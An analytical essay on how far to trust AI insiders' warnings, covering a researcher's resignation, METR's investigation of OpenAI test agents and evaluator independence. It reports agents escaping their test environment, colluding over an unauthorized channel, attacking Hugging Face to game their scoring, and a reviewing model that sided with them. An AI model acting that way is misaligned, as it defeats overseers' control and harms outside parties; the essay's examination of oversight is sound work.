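Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op" that somebody had long been preparing. He was responding to the researcher Parker Thayer, who believed it was the start of a sophisticated and well-funded campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". According to Ough (2026) in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Thayer's evidence is that accounts belonging to people who worry about extinction from AI shared Coxon's post in its first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show a post. Thayer says these people belong to funding networks that overlap with those of the AI companies.

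Thayer names two funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The first distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the second gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped start Skype. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also finds it suspicious that Coxon spoke up just as Bernie Sanders was proposing the most radical AI bill yet.

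The publicity involved some coordination. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that specialize in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. paddo attributes this to a press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees not to publish it before a set time, and that seems right. Coxon clearly wanted a large audience and prepared for one, but a frightened person would do that as readily as a hired one, so the exclusive is almost no help in judging his sincerity.

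Moskovitz and Tallinn give money to groups whose staff shared the thread, but that doesn't show that either man, or anyone they pay, had anything to do with Coxon's decision to resign. People who already worry about extinction are also the most likely to share a post about it, with or without a grant. And if Thayer's theory were true, investors in Anthropic would be funding a campaign for regulations that would destroy their own investment.

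Ough describes a more coherent version of the charge, in which the alarm serves regulatory capture. Coxon's thread would be an odd way to get rules that favour the leading companies, because he asked for something closer to a ban, called Anthropic irresponsible and urged its researchers to consider whether to continue as they were. Musk had his own interest as the owner of a competing AI company, and in the same month he said "Dario is right" about the need to slow down.

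The timing is also weak evidence, because a resignation on almost any date that autumn would have fallen close to something important. Anthropic was reportedly hoping to list its shares in mid-October, Sanders had been working on his bill before Coxon posted, and the midterm elections were two months away. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published his own warning a day or two before Coxon's post, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) noted. Coxon himself attributed the huge response to timing, and pointed to the recent cases of models escaping from their test environments.

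Two other allegations remain unconfirmed. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, reportedly linked Coxon to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. If Coxon has such ties, they might explain where he got his views. They would also make his alarm less surprising and so less informative, but they wouldn't mean he is wrong about what his colleagues believe.

The technology publication Pirate Wires reportedly found that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with third parties. Hiring a publicist is harmless, but a false denial would matter more than anything else his critics have alleged. It would show that he misled people about a plain fact, and readers have to take his word about the private conversations in his thread because nobody else can check them.

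### What the shares show

Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Employees there have to stay six months before they own any shares. If he really had been there for four, he would have received his first ones in early November, shortly before the company listed on November 19. (If he joined in July, he would have had to wait until January.)

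Neither Coxon nor Anthropic has published the size of his grant. If, for example, it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, two more months of work would have secured the first six months' portion, worth $500,000. To receive the other $3.5 million, he would have had to spend another three and a half years doing work he had come to think was wrong, so losing it is less clearly a sacrifice. The $500,000 would be a better measure of what he gave up by speaking in September instead of November.

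This rebuts the simplest accusation, that he was talking up shares he was about to sell. It is weaker evidence that his actions lost him money overall. He still has equity in OpenAI, and its value could rise if his warning persuades investors that AI is enormously powerful, or fall if it persuades Congress to ban superintelligence. The size of his stake isn't public, but for someone with $10 million in OpenAI shares, $500,000 would be a modest sum to give up for a clear conscience.

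Coxon also gained from resigning. He said he was leaving the industry, but in an interview with *Wired* he talked about becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditing or transparency body. Gizmodo notes that he will have more choices than he did the week before. He probably couldn't have counted on that, since earlier resignations with much the same message had reached a small fraction of the audience his did. Forfeiting his shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not evidence that his fears are correct.

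### Whether his colleagues were independent witnesses

Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's staff believe AI could kill everyone, and he held that opinion himself. This made him a better witness than Coxon to what the staff believe, so he didn't need to be independent of Coxon on that subject. Marks and Benton strengthen the case further. All three had reasons to stay quiet, since they still worked for a company that was about to sell shares.

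They are still three safety researchers at one company, and people who choose that job are likely to be unusually worried. Coxon's claim was about "the people building AI" in general. For broader evidence, Nolan mentions a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. The typical machine learning researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan also counts more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies who in July 2026 signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI development, though people can support such tools without expecting extinction.

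His colleagues' agreement is much weaker evidence that AI is that dangerous. Coxon had been listening to people like Hubinger for months and had read the same news about the same break-ins. If their fears helped form his, anyone who counts both Coxon's warning and Hubinger's is partly counting Hubinger's twice. The overlap is presumably only partial, because Coxon had also spent years at OpenAI watching models improve.

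Hubinger's reply was also fairly predictable, because his job is to prevent AI from escaping human control. Agreement from a senior pretraining researcher who had publicly doubted the danger would have been more persuasive.

Two kinds of cascade could explain why so many people seemed to agree at once. Lichtenberg describes the availability cascade, an idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happen to share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him over Sharma, who reached far fewer people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, as quoted by paddo, called the affair a preference cascade, in which people who already privately hold an opinion admit to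 it once somebody else has done so.

People in a preference cascade, Mowshowitz's term, reveal something new about themselves, while people in an availability cascade, Lichtenberg's term, only repeat what they have heard. Anthropic's researchers fit the first description, since they can't have formed their views of extinction overnight from a thread. Much of the wider public fits the second, including the singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, could belong to either group.

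### What he was in a position to know

The thread mixes things that Coxon saw and heard with things that nobody could have seen.

| Claim in the thread | How he could know | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI think it could kill everyone | Heard colleagues at two companies | Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed |
| Executives sound calmer in public than in private | Says he heard them himself | Marks says senior staff worry more, but nobody has published the private remarks |
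| Many at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes | Worked there for most of three years | Pachocki evidently has, but he is only one person |
| Anthropic thinks it must get there first | Worked there for a few months | Marks says fear of less responsible rivals keeps companies building |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Saw how fast models were improving | The summer's break-ins show part of this ability |
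| Catastrophe could come by 2030 | Could only estimate it | Other people's estimates |
| The world may need a temporary ban | No special knowledge | Amodei wants pacing without a halt |

Coxon's claim about executives' private fears is the most valuable part of his account, because only insiders can report such fears, but it is also the hardest to check. He neither named nor quoted anyone. An executive who recognized himself could confirm the claim at some personal risk, as Hubinger did with his own opinion. A denial would be weak evidence against the claim, because Coxon had described executives who keep these fears private.

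The 2030 claim is vague because "could" covers almost any probability. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sincerely agree that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. The endorsements from Coxon's colleagues therefore don't show that they share his view of how likely this is, or how soon it might happen.

Hubinger gave a number, but for a longer period. His "next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's decade had only a little over four years left. If the risk were 10% over ten years and spread evenly, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. It probably isn't spread evenly, since Hubinger considers current models low-risk and mainly fears superintelligence. Much of the 10% would fall before 2030 if superintelligence is expected in 2028, but hardly any would if it is expected in 2034.

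## The case for judging evidence instead of speakers

Coxon's critics looked into his shares, his start date and his publicist, but nothing they could have found would show how a superintelligent machine will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the same point about AI executives. On the book's website, they answer the question "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders" with a flat no.

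They don't defend the executives, and they note that the concerns Altman listed for Congress in 2023 left out the threat to humanity he had written about in 2015. But they think that anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to study AI. Knowing whether a chief executive can raise money by talking about danger may help us judge the executive a little, but it is hardly any evidence about the danger.

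Ng and Krueger also separated motives from facts. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They want people to stop arguing about executives' schemes and instead ask questions such as whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly once it is smarter than people.

They don't quite follow this advice themselves. They mention worried researchers, a Nobel laureate and a 15% estimate from Lina Khan, a lawyer who chaired the Federal Trade Commission. They also say that they had no corporate incentives when they advised Altman and Musk against starting OpenAI. These are all reasons to trust particular speakers. (They have a stake of their own, as authors of a book about the danger and leaders of a non-profit devoted to it, though on their argument that shouldn't matter.)

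### When a speaker's interests are relevant

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is called the ad hominem fallacy. Suppose a locksmith who sells deadbolts tells you that anyone could open your front door with a credit card. If the locksmith then does it in front of you, their interest in selling deadbolts doesn't matter. But if they tell you about a wave of burglaries nearby, you are relying on their word, and it's fair to ask what they earn from frightened customers.

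Insiders' statements also differ in how much they depend on trusting the speaker. Anyone who can follow Hinton's argument about digital networks pooling what they learn can judge it without considering his motives. Coxon's account of what executives say in private depends entirely on his word, so his critics were right to ask whether he had lied about his publicist. Many arguments can be checked only in part. A reader may follow every step of an argument that superintelligence would pursue goals nobody intended and still have to take somebody's word for how training shapes a model.

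Motives can matter even when the evidence is genuine, because an interested speaker may have chosen which evidence to show. Suppose a fairly safe model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and a dangerous one in 5%. If a listener picks one run at random and finds misbehaviour, the likelihood ratio in favour of danger is 5. If a company instead searches 500 runs for a bad one and publishes the same transcript, the ratio is only about 1.01, because even the safe model has a 99.3% chance of misbehaving at least once in 500 runs.

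### Whether novices can judge the evidence

Goldman proposed judging the speakers because he thought novices couldn't judge technical arguments. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees with him about the arguments, but thinks novices can't reliably judge the speakers either.

One of Goldman's tests is whether an expert has interests that could distort their judgment. People who deny climate change often have financial reasons to do so, but they accuse climate scientists of chasing grants and prestige. Levy doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he argues that someone who honestly doesn't know whom to trust can't compare these pressures without knowing a lot about how the science works.

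He finds the same problem with the other tests. Experts' agreement counts for more if they reached it independently, but all scientists rely on colleagues, and only an expert can tell when they rely on them too much. Track records can be just as hard to interpret. If your new brake pads work, your mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but you still don't know whether you needed them.

Levy compares novices with experts who commit *epistemic trespassing* by passing judgement in a field outside their own, as when a virologist declares that lockdowns were worth the economic cost. If trained experts are unreliable when they do this, he argues, novices who choose between experts must be at least as unreliable. People use tests like Goldman's mainly to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Levy thinks philosophers should give up on the problem of how novices can choose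 between experts and promote better-placed trust instead.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who ask novices to judge the technical arguments directly, and for any attempt to work out an executive's likelihood ratio, since a novice has to guess the numbers. But Levy is mainly discussing disputes that persist, and he allows that a track record can help someone choose between two mechanics. His examples also mostly involve a mature science whose consensus a novice would do well to accept. There is no such consensus on extinction from AI, so it is less obvious whom a novice should trust.

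If novices can't judge either the arguments or the speakers very well, someone competent could examine a company's evidence for them. They would still have to trust the examiner, but an examiner who publishes methods and data gives other experts a chance to catch mistakes, which a chief executive giving an interview doesn't. Outsiders can check a model's recent behavior this way, though not a forecast of extinction.

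### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack that month. People at first thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The larger figure came from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen beforehand. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel,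 and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to learn how their test would be scored so that they could cheat.

The investigators first visited OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of a break-in, so the sample would contain mostly the worst behaviour. The investigators pointed out that it was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader set on their third visit. By the end, they had received about 1,300 transcripts, spent six days on site and spoken with nine OpenAI researchers.

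They also tested whether this collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts were missing small parts.

Some of the account still depended on OpenAI's word.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | The investigators' own analysis |
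| Agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task | Their recorded reasoning |
| OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts | OpenAI's word, though the investigators noticed no sign of removal |
| The main model was for research and never meant for release | OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use that model either | OpenAI's word |
| The agents hadn't altered the record of their messages | The investigators thought alteration unlikely but couldn't rule it out |

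OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover, and left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, Wijk and colleagues could describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

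OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the basic terms of the work. The investigators sent OpenAI more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish thirty. They say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters the company hadn't disclosed.

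The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an act was plainly malicious. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have. These errors would probably make the agents' reasoning look more innocent, so the finding that agents knew they were exceeding their task is more reliable than the finer judgements about their motives.

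In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. This gives readers more reason to doubt the report's praise for OpenAI's openness than its count of 700 agents, which embarrassed the company and came from a large body of records.

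### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September would already be at the company when an incident happened, whereas an investigator who arrives afterward can see only what the company has kept. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. It says evaluators need relevant expertise, shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

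Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The evaluators wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR had put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

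METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason.

Still, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Outsiders usually can't interpret a company's silence about tests they have never heard of. METR's readers, however, know that important evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, so they can ask Anthropic or a regulator for it.

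The evaluators also caught a true statement that could have misled people. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the real figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Someone who read only the public statement could easily have imagined 1.3, and nobody outside the company could have corrected them without access to the private report.

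### Whether METR is independent

Most of the evidence is redacted, so a reader who believes the November estimate is mainly trusting METR. The writer SE Gyges argues that METR is too small, is not really independent, and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Karpf, who quotes this, adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators get similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic, he argues, they aren't independent, and if they earn a fifth as much for the same work, they will eventually apply to Anthropic.

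METR says that most of its money comes from donations. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that the organization takes no payment for its assessments. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over six months.

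So METR can afford better salaries than Karpf feared. It lists about 25 technical staff, and paying each of them $400,000 would cost $10 million a year. But it can't match Anthropic's shares, and its evaluators now work among colleagues who may hold more than $10 million each. Karpf's revolving door therefore remains a serious possibility, even if METR's donors are generous.

METR also depends on the companies for computing. It uses free credits from several of them, and the six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth. The credits were spent on the work and did not enrich anyone, so they are a weaker temptation than a fee. But METR could hardly have read the transcripts without them, which looks like the operational dependence that Anthropic says evaluators should avoid.

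The staffing objection is also hard to dismiss. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each of the six evaluators. Six people can examine a few questions thoroughly, but they can't monitor the whole company.

Karpf also complains that AI safety is a very small world, and METR's history supports this. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is partly financed by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. These connections don't show that METR has softened a finding, but people who share friends and funders may also share assumptions that wouldn't appear in a financial disclosure, such as the belief that a careful company at the frontier is better than none.

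METR's publications are better evidence of its independence than its funding policy. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk. In a test, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and reported several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. An evaluator that only wanted to please the companies it evaluates wouldn't have published these results. A harder test of METR's independence would be publishing a finding that forced a company to withdraw a profitable model.

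Revocable access is the most serious of these problems because it could influence even an evaluator who cared only about safety. Suppose a harshly worded report carried a 10% risk of losing access to a company where the evaluator expected to do ten more investigations. Publishing it would mean one fewer future investigation on average, so the evaluator might sincerely decide that milder wording was better for the world. The footnote by Wijk and colleagues shows that METR's staff think about this trade-off. METR can't simply switch to other companies, because very few are at the frontier. The model evaluations it has done without a developer's involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

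### Auditors and bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. Karpf replies that banks admit these supervisors because the law requires it, and that evaluators a company invites are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Andersen had a clear financial reason to be lenient. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting. But that was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, so the firm could have survived losing the client. The people who handled the Enron account felt most of the pressure, and many of them worked in Enron's building and had former colleagues on its staff. METR takes no fee, but its team at Anthropic will face similar social pressures.

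In some respects METR is in a weaker position than Andersen was. American law requires a listed company to have an auditor. A company that dismisses its auditor must promptly tell investors and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. Anthropic could end METR's access without any comparable duty to explain why. Without giving evaluators new powers, Congress could require companies to announce when an evaluator leaves and to publish the evaluator's account of any dispute.

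Congress responded to Enron by setting up a board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made an auditor wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. A similar waiting period for AI evaluators would address part of Karpf's objection about revolving doors, although it might make evaluators harder to recruit.

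Bank supervision is a less reassuring precedent than either Amodei or Karpf suggests. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had the legal authority that METR lacks and had found many of the problems, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time.

### What legal powers would add

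A government tester with legal powers could have removed several uncertainties in the OpenAI investigation. It could have ordered the company to preserve the main model and let investigators run it. It could also have extended the investigation to the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and questioned staff under oath about how they had selected the transcripts. OpenAI could still have asked it to keep trade secrets out of the public report, but an official would have made the final decision.

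The tester also wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. Companies that now look good for letting testers in would have to do so anyway, so their cooperation would reveal less about their sincerity. But the public would learn about companies that would never have volunteered.

Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators. If companies couldn't choose or dismiss these evaluators, the requirement would address much of Gyges's complaint about revocable access. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission some of the necessary powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

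Government testers would have problems too. The ordinary American civil service pay scale tops out just under $200,000, less than half of what Karpf says Anthropic offers beginners, so his argument about pay applies even more strongly to officials than to METR. A government may also be in a dispute with a company it tests. If the Pentagon had been in charge of testing Claude during its dispute with Anthropic, outsiders would have had good reason to doubt a bad result.

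The government could compel access and leave much of the testing to outside specialists at non-profits. The European AI Office has taken a small step in that direction by contracting METR to help it work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

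## Whether working at an AI company changes judgement, and how insiders' forecasts have fared

Even a government tester with full legal powers could report only what a model has done so far. When insiders talk about the next ten years, listeners have to decide whether working at an AI company has improved or distorted the insiders' judgement. They can compare how people inside and outside the companies answer the same questions, and check insiders' old forecasts against what happened.

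### Industry and university researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted replied, giving 2,778 responses. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5%. The median was also 5% among academics and among people in industry when each group was taken separately.

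Industry researchers thought an extremely good outcome was slightly more likely than university researchers did. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, the median for "extremely good" was 12.75% in industry and 10% in universities. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both groups.

If working in industry strongly affected how much people worried, this survey had a good chance of detecting it, since it detected other differences. The median answer was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the extinction question and 10% among those who had studied in Asia. Wording mattered even more in forecasts of AI capabilities. Respondents as a group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

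Two groups can have the same median and still differ in their views. Individual answers varied enormously, and people tend to choose round numbers. If 20% of academics and 40% of industry researchers had put the risk of extinction at 20% or more, both medians could still have been 5%.

The survey is also three years old. More recently, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), starting in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from its 339 experts, who include technical staff at frontier AI companies. It found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. These forecasts were about AI's abilities and effects on society, so they don't update the 5% figure for extinction.

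Murphy and colleagues found a large gap between the panel and the leaders of frontier companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. The panel was still far more cautious in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened.

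The leaders may expect faster progress because they see more. But people who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to start an AI company, and investors are more likely to back them. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

### Why "industry" says little about frontier companies

Most surveys put a researcher who trains Claude in the same "industry" category as an engineer who builds fraud detection software for a bank. The bank's engineer has no access to unreleased models and probably owns no shares in a frontier AI company.

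Frontier staff could hold very unusual opinions without affecting the industry median. Suppose 50 of 1,000 industry respondents work at frontier companies, and all 50 put the chance of extinction at 30%. The overall median would then fall about 53% of the way up everyone else's answers, ranked from lowest to highest, instead of halfway. Because so many people answered exactly 5%, the median would probably still be 5%.

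*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counted frontier staff separately, but included too few to show whether they think differently from other experts. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 227 gave a type of employer, and only nine of those worked at a frontier AI company. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so perhaps one to five of the nine rated any particular risk.

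The study shows that many people outside the companies are alarmed. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it could fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that their experts had no proven skill at forecasting.

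A smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), compared opinions more directly. The 111 AI experts who responded, about a tenth of those who received the survey, rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

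Fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry, so the gap of 0.3 between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. The industry respondents also disagreed more firmly than the academics with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The safety researchers' answers stood out far more than those of the industry respondents.

Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Perhaps understanding such arguments makes people worry, but people also read more about things that already worry them. The survey also drew most of its safety researchers from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

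### Who takes the job

Even a good survey of staff at frontier AI companies might not reveal whether the job changes their views, because people choose where to work. Suppose researchers who join these companies start out thinking there is an 8% chance of extinction, since worried people want to work on the problem, and a few years of owning shares and working with optimistic colleagues lower their estimate to 5%. If everyone else says 5% throughout, a survey taken at that point would show no difference between the groups.

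Anthropic's researchers may instead be more worried than most because the company hires worried people, in which case they would have expressed similar views before they joined.

A better study would question researchers when they receive a job offer from a frontier company, and again two years later, whether or not they took it. Those who accepted would still differ from those who declined, but the investigators would know what both groups thought beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute could eventually do something similar with LEAP, in which it surveys the same people repeatedly. Its spring survey included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the first one. If enough of them moved into or out of frontier companies, the institute could check whether their forecasts changed afterwards.

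### What drug studies show about funding

There is much better evidence about money and judgement in medicine. A 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

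The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as carefully as the other studies did, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received what. Any bias therefore probably came from choices that the usual quality checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

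As with Goldman's figures on cancer drugs, companies may simply have paid to test better products. But even if sponsorship explained the whole difference, about three-quarters of the favourable conclusions (50 of 67) would have been favourable without it. This supports giving sponsored research less weight rather than ignoring it.

These findings apply best to AI companies' tests of their own models. The company chooses the tests, decides what counts as a pass and writes up the results, so honest and careful employees could still produce a report that makes the product look better than it is. An outsider who looked only for fabricated data or sloppy methods would probably miss the bias.

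The findings apply less well to forecasts of extinction. A drug company nearly always wants its product to do well, whereas an AI executive might gain from either alarming or reassuring people. Drug studies also measure what happened to patients, while forecasts of extinction have no comparable data. The figure of 1.34 therefore can't serve as a standard discount for AI executives' claims.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded Grace and colleagues' survey of AI experts and helped to fund LEAP, another expert survey. Its main donor has invested in Anthropic, but the results don't obviously serve that investment, since LEAP's experts disagreed with Anthropic's chief executive about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

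### Forecasts that have come due

Past forecasts avoid some of these problems, because a forecast that comes true deserves credit no matter who paid the forecaster. Goldman considered past forecasts perhaps the best guide to who is an expert.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Wrong |
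| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Chatbots become popular, and capable AI assistants arrive in 2026 | Right, if a little slow |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Wrong |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians solve one of the Millennium Prize problems within 18 months | OpenAI solved it about two months after the deadline |
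| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months, and possibly almost all of it within a year | Much too early for most companies, but close for Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, April 2025 | AI doubles the speed of research at a leading AI company by about the end of 2026 | METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic in October |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Probably right, but hard to define |

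The forecasts in the table are well known and had deadlines, and bold forecasts tend to become better known than cautious ones, so the sample isn't random. The table can show what kinds of mistakes insiders make, but not how often.

Musk's record is the worst. He made the 2024 forecast shortly before his company xAI raised $6 billion, so he had an obvious reason to want investors to believe it. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute used 1.5 hours as the starting point for a question about software tasks. This was roughly the longest task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the best model could complete 80% of the time, whereas the smartest human can reliably complete tasks that take much longer.

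In October 2025, a month after the first deadline in his forecast, Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Most other companies were nowhere near that. Privileged access seems to have helped him predict what would happen at Anthropic, but he overestimated how fast other companies would follow. The 90% figure also doesn't measure AI's share of the work, since engineers still had to decide what to build and check the result.

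Altman called his AI research intern a goal and said OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it, so it was partly a plan and partly a prediction. In the month of the deadline, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved a famous mathematical problem in 88 hours. Most human interns couldn't do that, but mathematics isn't AI research, and Altman could have claimed success on much weaker evidence because nobody had agreed on what an "intern" had to do.

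Kokotajlo has the best record of the people in the table, and he made both forecasts when he was not working at an AI company. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* before joining OpenAI, and *AI 2027* a year after he left. The first was good on the technology. For example, it predicted that companies would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the largest models by 2023. It was less good on politics, where he expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into hostile ideological territories.

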